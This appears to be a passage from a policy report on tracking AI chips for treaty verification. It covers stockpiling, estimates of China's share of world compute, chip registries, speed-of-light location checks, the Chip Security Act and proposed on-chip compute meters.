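An agreement could discourage stockpiling by setting a cut-off date in the past. Owners would receive no allowance or compensation for chips sold after that date, so they would gain no reward for buying them once talks began. The makers' sales records could show when each chip left the factory. But the rule would penalise companies that had bought chips for ordinary reasons, and it would not stop a government from stockpiling chips it never intended to declare.

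Buy-backs would give chip owners a reason to come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites. Governments would also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repaired them in secret. Buying as many chips as were smuggled into China through 2025 would cost about $16 billion at $25,000 per H100e. Prices on China's grey market have been several times higher, so owners there might refuse that price. A generous price would encourage dealers to buy more chips to sell to the government, unless the scheme excluded chips bought after a cut-off date. People who bought smuggled chips would probably also need a promise that neither government would prosecute them.

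Governments can also start counting chips before they agree on any limits. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures that need to begin early. They suggest that governments monitor resales, require large cloud companies to report their sites, and help universities and start-ups move small clusters into large data centres. Sales records made before anyone expects a treaty are more trustworthy, because the people writing them have less reason to lie.

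Scher and Thiergart also propose wider export controls, which would leave fewer countries to inspect. This could backfire if they led to more stockpiling and smuggling, because there would be more chips that inspectors could not count.

MIRI's plan would have the United States and China exchange confidential yearly reports on the hardware, locations and capacities of their most important AI data centres before any limits take effect. Each side could then compare the other's reports with its own intelligence and ask about discrepancies before errors counted as treaty violations. But a government that expected strict limits later could leave some chips out of its first report, and would then have to keep omitting them from later reports.

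## Ways to track installed compute

Before it negotiates, a government may want to know how many chips exist and who has them. Chips are hardest to track when their owners are hiding them. Outsiders can estimate totals from sales, trade records and satellite images. Owners can report each chip to a registry, and some chips can help verify their location. Future chips might also measure how much computing they do.

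### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates, which cover sales, owners, imports and data centres. Epoch estimates each designer's sales differently because the companies disclose different information. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by an estimated price. AMD's MI325X probably sold for between $10,000 and $20,000, so $1 billion of revenue could mean anywhere from 50,000 to 100,000 chips. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates a price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

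The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip starts with two campuses serving Anthropic, which satellite images and Amazon's statements indicate held about 1.3 million of the chips by January 2026. You et al. judge that this was about half of the total, which gives 2 to 3 million chips, or roughly 1.3 to 2 million H100e.

For Huawei, You and colleagues rely on other analysts, whose estimates of its 2025 output run from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). They chose about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail. That equals 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. The interval looks too narrow, because the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 chips each of the 910B and 910C, which would be about 390,000 H100e, below the interval's lower end. The Commerce Department's figure is weaker evidence against the interval, because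 it may cover only chips made entirely within China.

Epoch AI then divides the sales among owners, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the most compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total.

The data-centre figures come from satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so more than half is outside the database. If the world total was near 40 million H100e when Epoch AI published that figure in September 2026, the sites average about 200,000 H100e each. The database therefore consists mostly of huge sites, where chips are hardest to hide.

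These datasets are a weaker check on one another than they appear. The sales estimate for Amazon depends on the data-centre estimates, and the ownership shares depend on the sales estimates. If Epoch AI has Nvidia's average price wrong, the error carries through to the ownership shares. Customs records are more independent because governments collect them for other reasons.

### China's share: 5% or 10%?

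Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* counts imports and domestic production instead, and finds that about 10% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China.

The ownership figure covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, but leaves out smuggled ones. Customs records can include smuggled chips, because bringing them into China usually breaks American law but not Chinese law. Trade with Malaysia gives some evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $25,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000 H100e. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because such gaps can also arise when goods only pass through a port.

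Adding estimates of smuggling to the ownership figure closes most of the gap. The shares below are based on an assumed world total of 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| What the Chinese total includes | H100e | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and domestic chips | 1.09 million | 5.4% |
| The same, plus ChinaTalk's count of smuggled chips | 1.54 million | 7.6% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 1.75 million | 8.7% |
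| The same, plus the top of Epoch AI's range | 2.69 million | 13% |
| Imports and domestic production | about 2 million | about 10% |

The import figure implies that China has 0.8 to 1 million H100e beyond its legal purchases and its own chips. This is about twice ChinaTalk's count of smuggled compute and somewhat above Epoch AI's median, but well within its range. Some of the difference may not reflect smuggling, because the import data may run into 2026 while the ownership data stop at the end of 2025. Customs records give the value and broad type of goods but not the model of chip, so analysts again have to estimate prices.

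The 5% figure is a better guide to how much compute Chinese companies can get without breaking American rules, while the 10% figure is a better guide to how much compute is in the country. Neither includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### A registry of individual chips

To let inspectors check whether a particular server belongs in a particular building, a government needs a chip registry, which lists individual chips with their owners and locations. An estimate of the total doesn't provide that information.

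Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, set out the idea in 2023 as part of a system for catching forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records that explained the snapshots. Governments would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could stockpile untracked chips. The rest of the system depends on this monitoring, because inspectors can't read a snapshot from a chip they don't know about.

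*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* later suggested an international registry. Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed combining a registry with limits built into the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a registry along with technical checks on location.

A registry has to record everything that can happen to a chip, and each report must be checked independently of the person who made it.

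| Event | Who reports it | How the registry could check |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip designer and the packaging plant | Compare the number of chips with the dies and memory used |
| First sale | Seller and buyer | The two reports must match |
| Move to another site | Owner | Inspect a random sample |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | The seller stays responsible until the buyer confirms |
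| Damage | Owner | Inspect the broken chip or take it back |
| Retirement | Owner | Witness the destruction |

The resale rule matters most for stockpiles. If the seller stays responsible until the buyer confirms the sale, an owner who sells 500 chips to a broker without reporting it still has to account for them. Car registration works the same way in many countries, where a seller who fails to report a sale may receive the next owner's fines.

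Reporting would cost little compared with the chips themselves. The world is adding roughly 3 million H100e a month, equivalent to about 150,000 eight-chip B200 servers. If recording each server's sale took $100 of staff time, an illustrative figure, reporting would cost $15 million a month, or about 0.03% of the price of the chips. Inspections would add to the cost, as would protecting the data, since a list of every large cluster in the world would interest spies and thieves.

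The US government has a stronger legal basis for tracking exported chips than chips sold at home. BIS already controls exports and later transfers abroad, and can attach reporting conditions to licences. It has no such authority over an American company that buys chips in the United States. Executive Order 14110 used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require reports on large American clusters, but the order is no longer in force.

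### Adding chips sold before the registry began

A registry that started with new chips would at first omit every chip already installed. But five American companies hold about 71% of the world's compute, so their inventories would cover much of what it omitted.

For the rest, the registry could begin with the makers' lists of serial numbers and first customers. Server builders could add which chips went into which machine. Each first owner would then confirm that it still had the chips or name the company it sold them to, and the registry would ask that company to do the same.

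Tracking chips that have already been sold will be easier if it starts soon, because US export rules require companies to keep their records for only five years. Firms can begin to discard the paperwork from 2022 sales in 2027. Ordering them to keep those records longer would cost little and would not commit anyone to building a registry.

Some owners would not register their chips voluntarily, so a government could make registration a condition of buying new chips, repairs or software support. After the deadline, it could list the serial numbers still missing, and second-hand marketplaces could check that list before a sale, much as car dealers check for stolen vehicles.

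Even with chipmakers' records, a registry would miss some chips. A registry run by the US government would also lack data on Huawei's chips unless the Chinese government agreed to supply it.

### How a chip can prove where it is

A registry records where owners say their chips are. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is roughly where it should be, and the leading method uses the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method through Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate. It works as follows:

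1. A trusted organisation sets up "landmark" servers at known locations.
2. A landmark sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
4. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and measures how long the reply took.
5. The time gives the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

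**greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur checks a chip that should be in Malaysia, and the reply arrives 5 milliseconds later. The chip is then at most 500 kilometres away, or 750 if the owner sent the signal through air, where it travels faster. Either limit rules out China, since even Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

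The method is hard to fool because a cheater can delay a reply but not speed it up. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or just that it has a bad connection. Several landmarks in different directions narrow the possible area, and a landmark in a neighbouring city can settle a doubtful case.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and even fewer could cover the countries where smuggling is most likely.

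### How accurate the method is

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports mandatory tracking, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 kilometres) in *The Chip Security Act* and says this is enough to identify the right country almost every time. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The two figures are compatible because the first is a median and the second is a best case.

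Both are good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not for some of the borders that matter most. Central Hong Kong is less than 20 miles from central Shenzhen, so a timed reply could not show whether an H200 had left a Hong Kong warehouse for the mainland. The method would therefore be a poor test of whether ByteDance and Tencent were keeping most of their chips outside the mainland, as their licences required.

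Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who worked with two colleagues at CSET to assess whether five kinds of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and the other ways of locating a chip, such as satellite positioning, all fell short on security.

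The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than landmark checks in any of them. This result is probably robust for routine checks, since a landmark can test thousands of chips before an inspector reaches a site. The team would still keep inspections, because somebody has to visit a site when the chips' replies look wrong.

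### Which older chips could gain it

Nvidia's chips already have most of the necessary hardware. According to AI Frontiers, the company would only need to update the firmware, the software built into a chip. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told the publication that the update would not take much work. The Foundation for American Innovation says that an update could in principle reach chips already abroad, and that a small team has demonstrated the method on an H100.

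Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, supports fewer chips. It relies on attestation, in which a chip sends signed reports about itself. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports this only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 demonstration suggests that the limit is partly a choice about which products to support. The H200, H800 and H20 are from the same generation as the H100, so they could probably gain the feature too. The older A100 predates the security features used in the demonstration and would probably need a weaker check. Only Huawei could update its own chips.

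Most smuggled chips are therefore new enough for the update, but their owners would refuse it and could also keep the chips offline. Investigators could still learn something from a refusal if most lawful owners accept the update.

As an illustration, suppose Nvidia has sold 2 million chips in a region, smugglers have taken 100,000 of them, and 95% of the rest reply when a landmark contacts them. About 95,000 lawful chips and 100,000 smuggled ones would not reply. An inspector who checked a random sample of all 2 million chips would find about 5% missing, but one who sampled only the chips that had not replied would find about half missing. This calculation requires a list of the chips that should reply, which is why IAPS would pair timed replies with a registry.

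An owner could also get around the check by physically attacking the chip. If they extracted its secret key, they could put the key in a cheap computer in Malaysia that answered on the chip's behalf. Each chip has its own key, so an owner would normally have to do this for every chip. Governments could afford that, and one design flaw might expose many chips at once, as with expiring on-chip licences.

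### What Nvidia already does

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If these are all B200s, they equal about 250,000 H100e, or roughly 0.5% of the world's compute.

The announcement leaves out the start date, the models covered and the penalty for refusing. The requirement has the same weaknesses as Nvidia's limit on Chinese revenue, since Nvidia profits from these customers and has little leverage over any that stop buying.

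American authorities have also used a simpler form of tracking. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that they hid tracking devices in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion. A hidden tracker helps investigators follow a shipment to a smuggler's warehouse, but it doesn't help them track chips already in use.

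### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Act is therefore likely to pass, but it was not yet law on 4 December.

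The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would not require timed replies. It lists them as one option, along with on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and other methods the Commerce Secretary may approve. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, finds a similar choice in the March 2026 text and objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so owners might know when to expect one. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show why it matters that audits come as a surprise.

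The March text gives the Commerce Secretary a year after the Act becomes law to require a security mechanism, up from 180 days in the original. The Secretary would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the Act becomes law this month, the Secretary could require the basic mechanism as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030.

These dates leave time for buyers who dislike tracking to stock up. At 2.5-fold growth, the world would add about 75 million H100e during 2027. If 28% of that went outside the United States, the same share as since 2022, around 20 million H100e could reach foreign buyers before the deadline, about as much as the world had at the end of 2025. Nvidia's own requirement would cover some of these chips, and Commerce could act sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes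 checks that governments could put in place within about a year, which suggests the deadline is achievable but leaves little time to spare.

The Act would reach some chips sold earlier because the requirement applies to a chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. An old H100 in Malaysia would need a mechanism when its owner resold it, but a stockpiler who never sells would not be affected.

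### Does Congress want a count of installed chips?

None of the three bills in the defence package would require companies to report all the compute they have. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to creating a chip registry. According to Rehman, section 6(c) would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman proposes making the record mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

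Even a complete record of exports would leave out chips inside the United States, so it would do little to reassure the Chinese government about an American declaration.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says that Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation. But shortly afterwards it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes the claim that tracking is infeasible much harder to believe.

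Nvidia has also objected on security grounds. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company saying that a secret backdoor would give hackers a way in. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group campaigning for the bill, says the bill rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would stop a chip from working in the wrong place. This answers the strongest version of the objection well, but any new firmware can still contain mistakes. Nvidia already accepts that risk whenever it updates its chips, though, and replying to a landmark requires much less access than shutting a chip down remotely.

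The privacy objection can also be answered for the location checks, but not for the optional record of owners and locations, which would show the government how much compute each foreign customer has. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out that a timed reply can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. CAIS Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would have to prove where the chips are, and that owners of data centres with no internet connection could choose audits.

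Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that knowing where a chip is reveals little about how it is used. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and timed replies would do nothing to enforce the November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. But tracking is aimed at smugglers, who move the chips themselves.

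The cost in lost sales is harder to judge. CSIS asks whether foreign customers would keep trusting American technology, and there is some evidence that they might not. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Governments elsewhere might also dislike a system that lets Washington check on their data centres.

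For now, buyers have few alternatives. Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, and Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, so a customer who refused tracking would mostly be giving up a place in the queue. Tracking would be more likely to drive buyers away if Chinese companies started exporting large numbers of good chips.

### Meters and other hardware

An inspector might want to know more than where chips are. Ansari assessed 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI, rating each on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative.

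The most mature tracking methods use data that companies already collect. Cloud providers record how many hours each customer uses and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Identity checks on cloud customers are also close to ready.

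Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster but are much less useful for a small one. Training the language model BLOOM in 2022 drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket may use. Weather forecasting and other heavy computing can produce similar readings. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm.

A meter inside the chip would be far more informative, because it could count the operations the chip performed. Researchers have proposed three designs:

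- **Many small locks.** Petrie proposed putting up to 10,000 tiny security circuits in each chip, each with its own allowance of computing. At under 40,000 transistors apiece, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Destroying a few would achieve little, but all of them are physically exposed.
- **One guard processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-resistant case would watch everything going in and out of the chip. Engineers can protect one case more easily than thousands of circuits, but an attacker who breaks it defeats the whole system. Nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.
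- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its own operations to help engineers find faults. This is the cheapest design and the only one that could cover chips already sold, but an owner who controls the firmware could probably change the readings.

Ansari judges that on-chip meters need research and development. He prefers to combine the designs, using existing counters for cooperative companies and guard processors where the stakes are higher. He also argues that a meter need not be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can see afterwards that someone tampered with it, which is how nuclear inspectors use seals.

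Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If development started now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Chips sold in the meantime would have no meter. If development finished in mid-2028 and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 200 million H100e would lack meters by then. Four years later, they would make up only 2% to 3% of the world's compute. But if 9% failed each year, about 140 million H100e would still work, seven times the world's total at the end of 2025. With 1.5-fold growth, only about 90 million H100e would lack meters, but they would make up close to a fifth of all compute after four years.

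### How the methods compare

| Method | Covers chips already sold? | Resists a hostile owner? | Exists today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from sales and customs data | Yes, but only as totals | Mostly, since the owner supplies little of the data | Yes |
| Satellite images | Yes, at large sites | Partly, since an owner can use small or ordinary buildings | Yes, for 44% of compute |
| Chip registry | Yes, if makers and owners supply records | No, without inspections | No |
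| Surprise inspections that check serial numbers | Yes, at known sites | Yes, if inspectors can get in | Yes, on a small scale |
| Timed replies | Probably back to the H100, if owners install an update | Partly, since an owner can go offline or steal a key | Demonstrated, not yet in general use |
| Signed reports to Nvidia's software | Only the newest generations | Only against weak attackers | Yes, for over 100,000 chips |
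| Cloud records and customer checks | Yes, if the chips are for rent | Partly, since a customer can split its work | Yes, but providers rarely pool records |
| Electricity monitoring | Yes, while the chips run | Partly, since other computing looks similar | Yes, for large sites |
| On-chip meters | No, except with weak existing counters | Unproven | No |
| Expiring on-chip licences | No, except perhaps a weak version | Unproven | No |

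No method in the table can identify individual chips already smuggled into China unless the owner or Beijing cooperates. A registry and timed replies could work within a year or two in Malaysia and Singapore, where cooperation is more likely and from which many chips are smuggled to China.
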